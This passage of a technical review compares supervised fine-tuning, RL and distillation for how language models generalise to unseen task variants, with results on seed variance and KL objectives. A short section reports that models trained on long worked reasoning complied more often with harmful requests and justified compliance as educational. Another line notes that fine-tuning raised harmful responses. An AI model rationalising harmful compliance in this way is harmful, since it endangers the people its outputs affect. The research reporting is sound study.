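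Several details favour SFT in this comparison. The best SFT model was trained with varied prompts, but Lin and colleagues describe no RL run that used them, so the RL model probably lacked that help. RL also worked poorly for Llama on Sokoban, where the trained model solved only 43% of puzzles in the trained case. For every method, the researchers report the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests, including the unseen variants. A developer who has only the trained case couldn't pick out that checkpoint, just as they couldn't pick out the early peak in Jin and colleagues' study.

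### Matching the data that RL uses

RL may also train on far more solutions than SFT does. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, RL sampled eight rollouts for each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the usual comparison, SFT trains on one correct answer per problem.

They started with that usual comparison, using two sources of answers for the student, Qwen2.5-7B. The larger Qwen3-14B supplied 15,607 correct answers, and Qwen2.5-7B itself after RL supplied 14,512. SFT on either set raised mathematics scores to about the level of RL. On twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, while SFT reached 38.7 with the RL-trained model's answers and 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's. A mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B reached 40.1, higher than either source alone.

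The recovered share varies widely between tests. For SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, it is 1.0 on the mathematics test MATH500, 0.28 on MMLU-Pro, and 1.29 on the planning test ACPBench, where the SFT model gained more than the RL-trained model.

Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT data in stages. They first matched the number of correct rollouts seen during RL, using 39,623 examples, and the student scored slightly below RL on the twelve tests. They then added wrong rollouts to match the total number seen during RL, about 138,000, and the student averaged 43.7, compared with 43.8 for RL. At this size, the best mixture took 90% of its data from the RL-trained model and scored 44.4.

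That last score supports rough equality between SFT and RL, but it doesn't show that SFT is better. The standard error of each average is about 0.4, so a difference of 0.6 is within sampling error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. They also found rough equality with a second student, Qwen3-8B-Base, for which the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

The wrong answers helped, which is surprising because SFT makes the model more likely to write whatever is in its data. Hou and colleagues asked two language models to judge the steps in samples of the wrong rollouts. One rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. In another run, the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones, and the average fell only from 43.7 to 43.4. The student seems to learn more from the steps than from the final answers.

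More data also means more training, which might explain the gain by itself. To check this, the researchers trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct rollouts, using nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set. The model did worse on the twelve tests than it did with the full set, so the variety of rollouts mattered too.

### How much of the gap is answer format?

Hou and colleagues report an MMLU-Pro score of 9.2 for the untouched Qwen2.5-7B, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 45.0. RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7, so most of the apparent 36.5-point gain may have restored what the model could already do under another test setup.

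Answer format is a likely cause of the low MMLU-Pro scores. The training prompts in Hou and colleagues' experiment ask for the final answer inside a LaTeX box. If the MMLU-Pro grader accepts only another form, it will mark a correct letter in a box as wrong. This would explain the score of 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. It would also fit the sudden drop from 21.3 with 30% of the data from Qwen3-14B to 3.8 with 50%, since a model is unlikely to lose its knowledge of ten-option questions that abruptly.

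Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Their MMLU-Pro prompt tells the model to put the letter of its answer in a box, the format used in their mathematics training. With this prompt, SFT on worked mathematics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 61.8 to 74.4. This evidence is only indirect because the models and data differ from those of Hou and colleagues.

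The twelve tests include MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+. The results change considerably when these two tests are removed. The table covers the small datasets, with one correct answer per problem, and its shares are calculated from the individual test scores.

| Source of the SFT answers | Recovered share, all 12 tests | Recovered share, other 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.12 | 0.59 |
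| RL-trained model | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.97 |

On the ten remaining tests, the mixture came close to RL with only one answer per problem. This correction is rough because format may have affected other tests too. The untouched model scored 10.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while its developers report 56.3 for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

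The correction supports the view that SFT can generalise but weakens the evidence about why. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger datasets. The extra rollouts may have taught the student to reason better on new subjects, or to write answers that the grader could read.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues' explanation is that larger datasets contain more of the rare methods for solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each rollout, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and merged the labels into 138 methods. The RL-trained model's answers covered 101 of these with one rollout per problem and 132 with eight, close to the 137 that appeared during RL.

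To test whether this coverage matters, the researchers built a training set from rollouts that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, the student trained on this set used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for a student trained on the ordinary data, so the data influence which methods a student tries. The grader marked 40 of the first student's uses and 108 of the second's as correct, but these counts are weaker evidence because they depend on the same MMLU-Pro grader.

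They also prove a result about a very small model with a single attention layer. Each question has K correct answers, one for each method, and each test prompt contains the clue for only one method. After a step of RL, the model gives all K answers about the same probability, and it can then follow whichever clue appears. After a step of SFT, the outcome depends on a method's share p of the training answers:

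$$p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{error of order } \frac{1}{K^3}, \qquad\qquad p \le \frac{1}{K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{probability of the right answer at most } \tfrac{1}{2}$$

SFT thus learns the common methods and misses the rare ones, even though the model does well on the training problems in both cases.

The theorem explains the failure of SFT better than it explains the benefit of more data. The shares for one question add up to 1, so at most log K methods can reach the first threshold, which means four methods out of 100. A larger sample from the same source leaves the shares roughly unchanged. The proof also assumes that RL starts from a model with no preference among methods and maximises the exact average reward. In practice, RL can learn only from the methods it samples.

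### When worked reasoning carries over

Ren and colleagues studied SFT on reasoning in more detail. They fine-tuned models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B that reached the correct answer. They tested the models on coding, science and following instructions. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the mean length of its responses to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

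| Training updates | AIME24, mathematics | LiveCodeBench, coding | GPQA-Diamond, science | IFEval, instructions | GPQA response length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. Researchers who stopped after one pass would see large gains in mathematics, small gains in coding and science, and a drop in instruction following, and could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

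Part of the early fall probably comes from unfinished answers. The models could write at most 32,768 tokens, and responses to the science questions averaged 23,300 after 20 updates, so many must have come close to the limit or reached it. Early in training, the model copied the length of the worked solutions before it could use them to reach an answer.

This is the reverse of the early peak that Jin and colleagues saw in the card game. The two results are compatible if the effect of long training depends on the examples. A model soon learns all it can from short answers under one rule, but it needs many passes to learn long solutions. Ren and colleagues also produced a late decline by doubling the learning rate, holding it constant and training for sixteen passes.

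They agree with Hou and colleagues that the quality of the examples matters. They also found that repeating problems helped. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,560 problems gave a science score of 59.9, compared with 46.8 for one pass over 20,480. Hou and colleagues found that new rollouts worked better than repeated ones, but their full dataset has about eight rollouts for each problem, so the student still sees every problem about eight times. Both results fit the idea that a student benefits from returning to a problem, and benefits more if it sees a different solution each time.

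Ren and colleagues also compared different kinds of solutions to the same problems. Human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are often short and skip steps, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score from 37.5 to 20.4. Short summaries from Qwen3-32B raised it to 40.3, and the full reasoning raised it to 55.1.

A further experiment used only Countdown, an arithmetic game much like General Points in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. After SFT on 20,000 worked games, the same model rose from 14.7 to 41.7 on competition mathematics and from 37.5 to 43.8 on coding. The game contains no coding and little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the model probably learned habits such as checking a result and abandoning a failed attempt. But InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at the start, went only from 53.7 to 54.5 on MATH500 with the same training. In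 another series of experiments, which used the mathematics data, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved little or got worse on every test.

The long solutions also made the models less safe. When Ren and colleagues gave them 300 harmful requests, the models complied much more often after training on full reasoning than on short summaries of the same solutions. In many responses, the model justified complying, for example by calling the request educational. An automatic detector found such justifications in 67% of responses after training on full reasoning, 31% after training on summaries and 6% before training.

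Only one of these experiments includes an RL model for comparison. Ren and colleagues trained models with RL and SFT on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because they did not match total computation and RL is sensitive to how the reward is set up.

### Are the variants still unseen?

One objection is that varied examples make the test easier by bringing it closer to the training data. After a model has seen face cards worth 7, 8, 9 and 10, a face card worth 5 is only another change of a kind it has already seen. Likewise, a model that has practised Sokoban with thousands of random command words may treat numbers as another set of names. The developer has to know beforehand which part of the task will change. For example, Lin and colleagues kept the target at 24, so a model trained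 on their varied face cards might still ignore a prompt that asked for 30.

The objection is strong against the results with varied prompts and bare answers. Reusing particular values doesn't seem to explain those results, since Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same with face cards at 5, which training never used, as at 7 (71% and 70%). But both tests change the same sentence that training varied, so they show that a model can learn to read that sentence, but not whether it would read others.

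The results with worked reasoning are stronger evidence. After training on a single rule, Llama solved 86% of hands in which face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and training on Countdown improved coding, which is far removed from any variant of the game. But worked reasoning alone is not always enough. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 22% on Sokoban when the commands were arbitrary symbols. This may be because a worked card solution has to state each card's value, which leads the model back to the rule, while a Sokoban solution can use "up" and "left" until the end, where it needs the new commands.

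### Where the best examples come from

The other objection is that the best examples in both comparisons with RL came from models already trained with RL. Lin and colleagues used such a model as the teacher, and Hou and colleagues' main source was the model that SFT was meant to match. When Hou and colleagues used only Qwen3-14B, 138,000 rollouts raised the average on the twelve tests to just 36.7, a recovered share of 0.29. More data closed the gap only when most of it came from the RL-trained model.

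The results are therefore good evidence that written solutions can pass on what RL taught, but they don't show that a developer could do without RL. The low score for Qwen3-14B's answers doesn't establish that RL is needed either, because answer format may explain part of it and because the RL-trained model, unlike Qwen3-14B, is closely related to the student.

Some of the evidence avoids the objection. In the experiments with varied prompts and bare answers, search programs supplied every solution, and Qwen2.5-7B still went from 0% to 89% on numbered Sokoban commands. Ren and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as released, without further RL on their problems. They got similar results with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, but that model had learned its long reasoning through RL, so those solutions still depended on earlier RL.

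Human-written solutions would be a cleaner test, and the ones from NuminaMath did badly. But those solutions often skip steps, so they may have done badly for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. None of the three studies includes a large set of complete human reasoning, with the failed attempts and checks left in. Such a set could separate the value of detailed examples from the value of earlier RL.

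## The case that the trained task leaves the rest open

The first two views differ on whether a model can learn a rule from copied answers. On a third view, neither copying nor trial and error can guarantee that it will, because many different models fit the trained case perfectly. Which of them a developer gets depends on the starting weights and the algorithm as well as the data. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who trained the same model dozens or hundreds of times and compared the results.

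### Prompts with zero probability

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument about language models in general. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to updates of an existing model. The argument has four steps.

1. Fitting brings a model's probabilities close to those of the data. The usual measure of the remaining distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

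$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here p(x) is the probability of a text x in the fitted data and q(x) is the model's probability for it. A text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum.

2. A language model nevertheless assigns probabilities to the next token after any text whatever, including texts that the fitted data never contain.

3. A prompt z for an unseen variant is a text of that kind, so p(z) = 0.

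4. Two models can therefore agree on everything in the fitted data, disagree completely about what follows z, and have exactly the same loss. More data of the same kind would not separate them, because z would be missing from those data too.

Statisticians call such a model *non-identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data cannot single it out. Ye and colleagues attribute what the model writes after z to inductive biases. These include properties the model had before the update and restrictions the algorithm adds, such as changing only one layer.

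Two simple programs for General Points illustrate the argument. One treats the jack as 10 whatever the prompt says, and the other reads the jack's value from the prompt. If the rule stays fixed at 10 and both programs give the supplied answers a probability of 1, both have an SFT loss of zero, and more hands under the same rule would not change that. The programs behave differently only when the prompt gives the jack another value.

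Adding some hands in which the jack counts as 8 eliminates the first program, but not one that uses the stated value when it is 8 or 10 and uses 10 otherwise. Ye and colleagues list adding such data as one way around the problem, and note that it works by making the variant part of the trained case. In practice, models often go further than the data require. The models that Lin and colleagues trained on varied face cards also handled a value that never appeared in training, so the algorithm must have favoured something closer to reading the prompt than to a list of exceptions.

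Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the tie in a small experiment. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's. On such prompts, the trained models made the counts match 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds, while untrained networks never did. The researchers then trained two more kinds of model with an extra loss term, one using helpful examples and the other harmful ones. All three kinds reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the counts match.

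Real training data rarely give a prompt a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. Suppose one prompt in a million sets the jack to 11, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 where the data give it 1. This adds 10⁻⁶ × ln 1000, or about 0.000007, to the average loss per prompt, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They show that, in a simplified model of pretraining data, a distribution can lack this ability even when it is arbitrarily close to one that has it.

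### The same gap in training on the task

The main objection to using this argument against outside updates is that it doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. A prompt that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the RL objective either, so the two card programs also earn the same reward. RL does cover some texts that supplied answers lack, such as the model's own half-finished mistakes, but the sentence with the new rule is absent under both methods. So the argument alone cannot show that outside updates are worse than training on the task.

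It also shows only that there is no guarantee. We can't infer how often an algorithm will find a badly behaved model with a perfect score from the fact that one exists. An algorithm that happens to be strongly biased toward the program that reads the prompt might find that program every time.

Those who think the two routes differ can reply that each may favor a different solution among those with equal scores. RL strengthens things the model already does in response to a prompt, while SFT moves it towards text from another source, so the two could reach different solutions even from the same starting weights. This is plausible, but the argument then depends on an empirical claim, not on logic alone. Testing that claim requires knowing how much solutions vary between runs of the same method, since two such runs may differ as much as an RL run and an SFT run do.

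### One hundred runs with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this variation for BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second. All runs used the same pretrained weights and examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

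They then tested each model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that relies on it will accept that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the standard test and on three kinds of pair where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50% on the last three rows.

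| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard test | 84 | below 0.5 | 83.6 to 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 17 | 0 to 66 |
| Distracting prepositional phrase | 41 | 18 | 4 to 76 |
| Passive sentence read as active | 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 |

On the standard test, any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. But when subjects and objects were swapped, one run got everything wrong and another got two thirds right. Later work cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the more and less successful runs lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space, with higher loss between them.

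The passive sentences differed in that every run failed on them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the trained kind. On their account, when such models differ on a new kind of input, the procedure has left that behaviour open. When they all fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the data or the architecture. A low score from a single run is not enough to tell which case applies.

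D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images, so some changes expose much more variation between runs than others do. A run's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on altered ones, so a developer could not have used the standard scores to pick the best run for pixelated photographs.

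### Students that differ from their teachers

A distilled student that learns the teacher's full probabilities receives much more information than one that learns only final answers. This might reduce the variation, or even make the student a copy of its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this on image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They distinguished a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how often its top answer matches the teacher's.

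In one experiment, teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher exactly. The teacher classified 70.5% of the test images correctly, and the student gave the same answer as the teacher on only 77.2%. When the student started from the teacher's own initial weights, agreement was 77.1%. Agreement came close to 100% only when the researchers started the student more than a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's final ones.

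Even 77% may overstate how much a student takes from its own teacher, because any two accurate models agree on the answers they both get right. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this by training other students on an independent teacher. When the teachers were groups of networks, these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The results show that distillation can produce a good student that is not a copy of its teacher. They are weaker evidence for the non-identifiability argument, which assumes a perfect fit to the trained case. Stanton and colleagues' students agreed with the teacher on only about 79% of the training images, and on 83% after more than sixteen times as much training. The researchers attribute this mainly to the optimiser's failure to find a matching solution, even though one existed. When they distilled a much smaller network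 on handwritten digits, with plenty of images, agreement exceeded 99%.

Later studies disagree about how much it matters that a student closely matches its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that students never fully match a teacher of the same design, but finds that on small datasets, students that match more closely tend to benefit more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between how closely a student agrees with its teacher and how well the student performs. A model given an outside update may therefore perform as well as a trained one while answering many individual problems differently.

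### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Random seeds reveal how much one method varies. Evidence that different methods favour different solutions comes from Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a restricted change to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

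If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is usually small, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the resulting weights by decomposing each matrix into singular vectors, which are directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions still closely resembled directions in the original model. LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call "intruder dimensions". The random seed used to initialise LoRA had no effect on this structure, so the difference came from the method.

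LoRA and full fine-tuning of the language model RoBERTa reached equivalent accuracy on six text-classification tasks, but full fine-tuning lost more of the model's original ability to predict text. With other settings, such as a high learning rate, LoRA lost more. To test whether the intruder dimensions cause this loss, the researchers took a LoRA model trained on mathematics and reduced the strongest such dimension in each matrix to 0.3 of its size. This barely affected the trained task, lowering test accuracy by 0.1%, but it reduced the forgetting caused by fine-tuning by 33.3%.

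This supports the reply that the algorithm can determine which of several equally scoring solutions training reaches. But it concerns the loss of old abilities, not failure on a new variant of the task. Both methods also used the same supplied answers for training. Testing whether RL and SFT differ in a similarly systematic way would require separate repeated runs.

### How large the spread is in newer models

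Larger models might vary less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Predictions also converged more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones, which would make sense if data determine behaviour mainly where they are plentiful.

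Large models have this problem too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using LoRA and three seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. Yet all three runs always reasoned in Greek, which shows that a training procedure can completely determine one behaviour while another still varies between seeds.

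Some effects are also large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning increased a measure of harmful responses in every case tested, though in the most variable case the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that repeated runs of synthetic document fine-tuning varied little compared with the effects studied, typically 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat the measured variation as a lower bound because any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

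Training runs can split into distinct groups instead of varying smoothly around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly could not. The researchers saw a similar split among 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B after replacing each copy's last layers with random weights and continuing training on data that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, and the rest reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format every time.

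The starting model can matter more than the update. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world.

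On new problems of this kind, the median model scored 89%. On problems that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Rerunning only the fine-tuning with different seeds changed the results much less, except for models near the borderline. The pretrained models had apparently formed different internal maps of the cities, and fine-tuning on separate regions did not show whether the two halves of a map fitted together.

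Yang and Park next tried to transfer this advantage to two models that generalised badly. Distilling a good model's output probabilities on the pretraining text made each student's predictions more like the teacher's, but after fine-tuning both still scored about 7% on mixed regions. When they instead pulled the students' activations in one layer towards the teacher's, and kept doing so during fine-tuning, the scores rose to 28% and 27%. The transfer was only partial, since the teacher was one of three models that had scored at least 40%. The result still suggests that copying a model's outputs can leave out what determines how it will learn next. The setting is artificial, but copying activations also improved generalisation in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, raising its accuracy on unseen two-step problems from 25.6% to 40.3%.

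### Comparing an update with the spread

If separate training runs differ on a variant, no single run defines what training would have produced. An outside update matches training if its results could plausibly have come from another training run. The invented scores below show how this changes the recovered share.

| Model | Trained case | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 20 | 20 |
| Trained on the task, five seeds | 79, 80, 80, 80, 81 | 48, 55, 60, 66, 71 |
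| Outside update, one run | 80 | 50 |

The trained runs average 60 on the variant, so the recovered share is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. With only one training run, the share could have been anywhere from 0.59, using the run that scored 71, to 1.07, using the one that scored 48. The five scores have a standard deviation of 9.0, so a sixth run would typically differ from their average by about 9.0 × √(1 + 1/5) = 9.9 points. The outside update falls 10 points short of that average, which is about the difference one would expect from another seed.

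One run of the outside update is too little evidence to show that the two methods are equal. Suppose the researcher repeats it with five seeds and gets 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56. The difference between the averages is still 10 points, with a standard error of √(9.0²/5 + 4.7²/5), or about 4.6. If the methods had the same true average, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fourteen. With ten runs of each method and the same averages and spreads, such a gap would arise less than one time in a hundred, and the researcher could fairly conclude that the update falls short on average.

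Part of the spread in scores between runs comes from the test itself, because different models happen to succeed on different questions in a finite sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times and found that a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set corresponded to only about 0.21 points of real difference in ability. A larger test reduces this noise. When runs split into successes and failures, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an average of 60 may not describe any of them, so it is better to compare how often each method succeeds.

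Agreement on individual answers needs a similar baseline. McCoy and colleagues' 93.1% is a reasonable target for an outside update on the standard test, since separate training runs agree with each other no more often than that. The target is much lower on unfamiliar inputs. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their ImageNet models on photographs of objects in unusual settings, two runs of the same procedure disagreed on 51% of the images.

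By this standard, the near-tie between SFT and RL in Hou and colleagues' single runs is less precise than it appears, since another seed might have produced a clear gap in either direction. SFT's collapse on a changed rule is less likely to be luck, because Lin and colleagues reproduced it.

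## Does it matter whose attempts the model learns from?

Many researchers think RL tends to do better than SFT on new variants, such as the changed card rule that Chu and colleagues tested, because the model learns from its own attempts. If they are right, an outside update could gain the same benefit without a reward by having a teacher correct the model's own attempts instead of giving it finished answers.

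### How small errors add up

The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert's actions. An expert driver rarely leaves the road, so the examples hardly ever show how to get back onto it. A learner that makes one mistake may reach a situation that its examples don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from what the examples show.

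Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert would also meet. Over H steps, the expected number of mistakes is

$$H\varepsilon \;\text{ if mistakes do not spread,} \qquad \text{up to } H^2\varepsilon \;\text{ if they do.}$$

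In a simple bad case, one mistake makes every later step wrong too. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task then has about 4.9 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. A 1,000-step task has about 368 instead of 1, so making the task ten times as long produces about 75 times as many wrong steps.

The usual remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert correct it in the situations that follow. Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that gradually shift control from the expert to the learner, and tested them on a racing game and a Mario game. Such methods can reduce the bound to nearly linear growth in H. But they don't help in every setting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that after N practice episodes, the learner's shortfall can still be proportional to H²/N, even if it can ask the expert about every situation it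 visits. The two results are compatible because the earlier bound takes the error rate ε as given, while the later one includes the practice needed to learn.

In a language model, each token is a step and the text so far is the situation. A wrong token early in a solution can lead to text that no teacher's answer contains. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for models that reason at length, since they can go back and correct mistakes. The argument is also about drift during an attempt, and a new rule in the prompt is missing from on-policy training too. This gives a better reason to expect gains from on-policy training on harder instances, which need longer solutions, than on changed rules.

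### Choosing the rollouts and the loss separately

A comparison of SFT with RL usually changes the rollouts, the loss and the reward together. Distillation makes it possible to change only the rollouts. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write its loss with a free choice of who generates them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\, \pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

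Here π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and ρ is whichever model generates the rollout y, which has m tokens. At each position, both models receive the same preceding text, and D measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. Off-policy distillation uses the teacher's rollouts, and on-policy distillation uses the student's. On-policy distillation is still an outside update because the corrections come from the teacher and nobody scores the rollouts by success.

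The usual choice for D is the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Its two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where v runs over all possible next tokens. The card hand J, 4, 6, 4, with the jack worth 10, shows how they differ. Suppose that only three tokens can begin the formula. Both 10 and 4 can start a correct one, but 7 isn't in the hand. The probabilities below are invented.

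| Next token | Teacher | Narrow student | Broad student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL from the teacher | | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the narrow student heavily for giving 4 too little probability and scores the broad student better. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it penalizes the broad student for its illegal 7s and scores the narrow student better.

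The two directions of KL also differ in how strongly they change a token's raw score. Under forward KL, the strength is the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token, which never exceeds 1. For the narrow student, forward KL raises the score of the token 4 with strength 0.48, while reverse KL raises it with strength of about 0.05. For the broad student, reverse KL lowers the score of the token 7 with strength 0.79. If the teacher's probability for 7 were one in a million, this would rise to 2.7, and it has no upper limit. Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in the rollouts can change the average forward-KL update only a little, provided that the scores don't respond too sharply to the weights, but no such guarantee exists for reverse KL.

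Researchers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's rollouts and reverse KL with the student's, partly because each pair is easy to estimate from sampled tokens. With one token sampled from the teacher, the forward loss becomes −log π_θ of that token, which is SFT on the teacher's answers. The reverse loss becomes a form of RL in which a token's reward is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Comparing these standard pairs can't separate the effect of the rollouts from the effect of the loss.

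### Testing all the combinations

Piskorz and colleagues also tested the unusual pairs. They distilled Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, and repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in medicine and in science, and Countdown with three numbers. They first trained a separate teacher on each task so that students could learn the task from it. Each student then trained for 150 updates at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ or 5×10⁻⁵. The main Llama experiments used three seeds for each combination.

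Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy combination scored 72% and the best off-policy one 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either source of rollouts and either learning rate, but reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

On the medical questions, at the lower learning rate, the benefit of training students on their own rollouts depended on the loss. With forward KL, students scored 67.0% after training on their own rollouts and 68.2% after training on the teacher's. With reverse KL, they scored 69.3% and 5.7%, respectively. A researcher who tested only reverse KL would conclude that on-policy data adds more than 60 points, while one who tested only forward KL would find no benefit. The 5.7% score varied a lot between seeds, and it rose to 27.0% when the teacher sampled its rollouts more randomly.

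To check the pattern, the researchers wrote rollouts by blending the two models' predictions, shifting the blend in small steps from strongly favouring the teacher to strongly favouring the student. On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% throughout. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL did well with text that favoured the student and badly with text that favoured the teacher.

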